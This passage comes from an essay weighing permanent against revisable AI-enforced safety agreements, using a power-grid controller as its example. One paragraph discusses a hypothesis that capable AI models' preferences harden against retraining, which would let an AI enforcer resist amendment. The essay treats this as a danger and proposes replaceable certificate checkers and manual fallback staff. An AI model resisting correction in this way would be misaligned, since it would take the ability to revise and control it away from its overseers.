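The argument is strongest for catastrophes that must not happen even once. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a ban on some weapon is a mistake. Keeping a mistaken ban forever would do 1 unit of harm, and lifting a sound one would do 1,000. A permanent ban then has an expected harm of 0.1 units. Even if later people were sure to correct a mistaken ban, a revisable ban would be better only if the chance of their lifting a sound one was below 1 in 10,000. If lifting a sound ban did only 10 units of harm, the threshold would be 1 in 100. Most clauses in a safety agreement, including the blackout ceiling, are probably closer to the second case.

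### Moral error and open options

The main argument against permanence is that the founders may be wrong about what matters. Article V of the American constitution prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. Congress banned the trade as soon as the clause expired. If the clause had had no end date and an advanced AI had enforced it, it could have protected the trade indefinitely.

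MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend partly on new generations who don't simply inherit their elders' views. If the present generation can design its successors, that source of correction could disappear. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he therefore recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a fixed term, perhaps 20 years, unless people reauthorise them. If AI greatly speeds up events, the term could instead be set as an amount of computing.

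MacAskill's example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years. The permanent agreements took effect four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States.

Critics question the forecasts behind this advice. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises treating AGI as inevitable and quotes MacAskill and a co-author as an example. Temporary terms would make sense for an uncertain safety agreement even if AGI never arrived, but the case for large new institutions to prevent lock-in depends much more on those forecasts.

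MacAskill's book accepts what it calls a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to limit competition between countries and values could itself become the dominant power that MacAskill fears.

### Fixing only the right to revise

One compromise is to make the amendment procedure permanent and leave everything else open to change. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist every influence except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. On the grid, the software could reject any amendment that removed a party's vote, raised the threshold for later amendments or gave a clause no expiry date. The parties could still change the blackout ceiling, the world model and the backup controller.

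Norway similarly requires one parliament to propose an amendment and two thirds of the next to approve it after an election. Amendments may not contradict the constitution's basic principles. If each parliament had a one-in-ten chance of accepting a harmful change during a passing panic, and the panics were independent, the change would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of passing both stages. But the same delay would hold up an urgent repair, so the grid's parties should reserve it for changes that would be hard to reverse.

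Even a permanent right to revise needs a definition, and that definition could be wrong. The list of voters might leave out the care homes, or digital minds that later generations think should have a vote. The parties would need a way to add voters without letting the present ones exclude their opponents or outnumber them with new allies. The right is also worth little if all the voters rely on one AI adviser. Voters could also use the right to lift a ban that prevents a catastrophe.

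The system that enforces the rules must also accept the revision. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that as AI models become more capable, their preferences will settle and become harder to reverse by further training. It also proposes tests that could disprove this. If the prediction is right, an AI enforcer could become as resistant to amendment as the systems that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought people might have to buy out. Guaranteed-safe AI can reduce this danger by leaving enforcement to a simple certificate checker, which has no preferences and which engineers can replace.

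The grid's parties could also keep enough trained staff and manual equipment to run the network without the controller. The operator might misuse this to escape its obligations, so disconnecting the controller should require people from more than one party. The hospitals would have a slightly weaker guarantee in any year, but the parties could still disconnect the controller if the amendment procedure failed.
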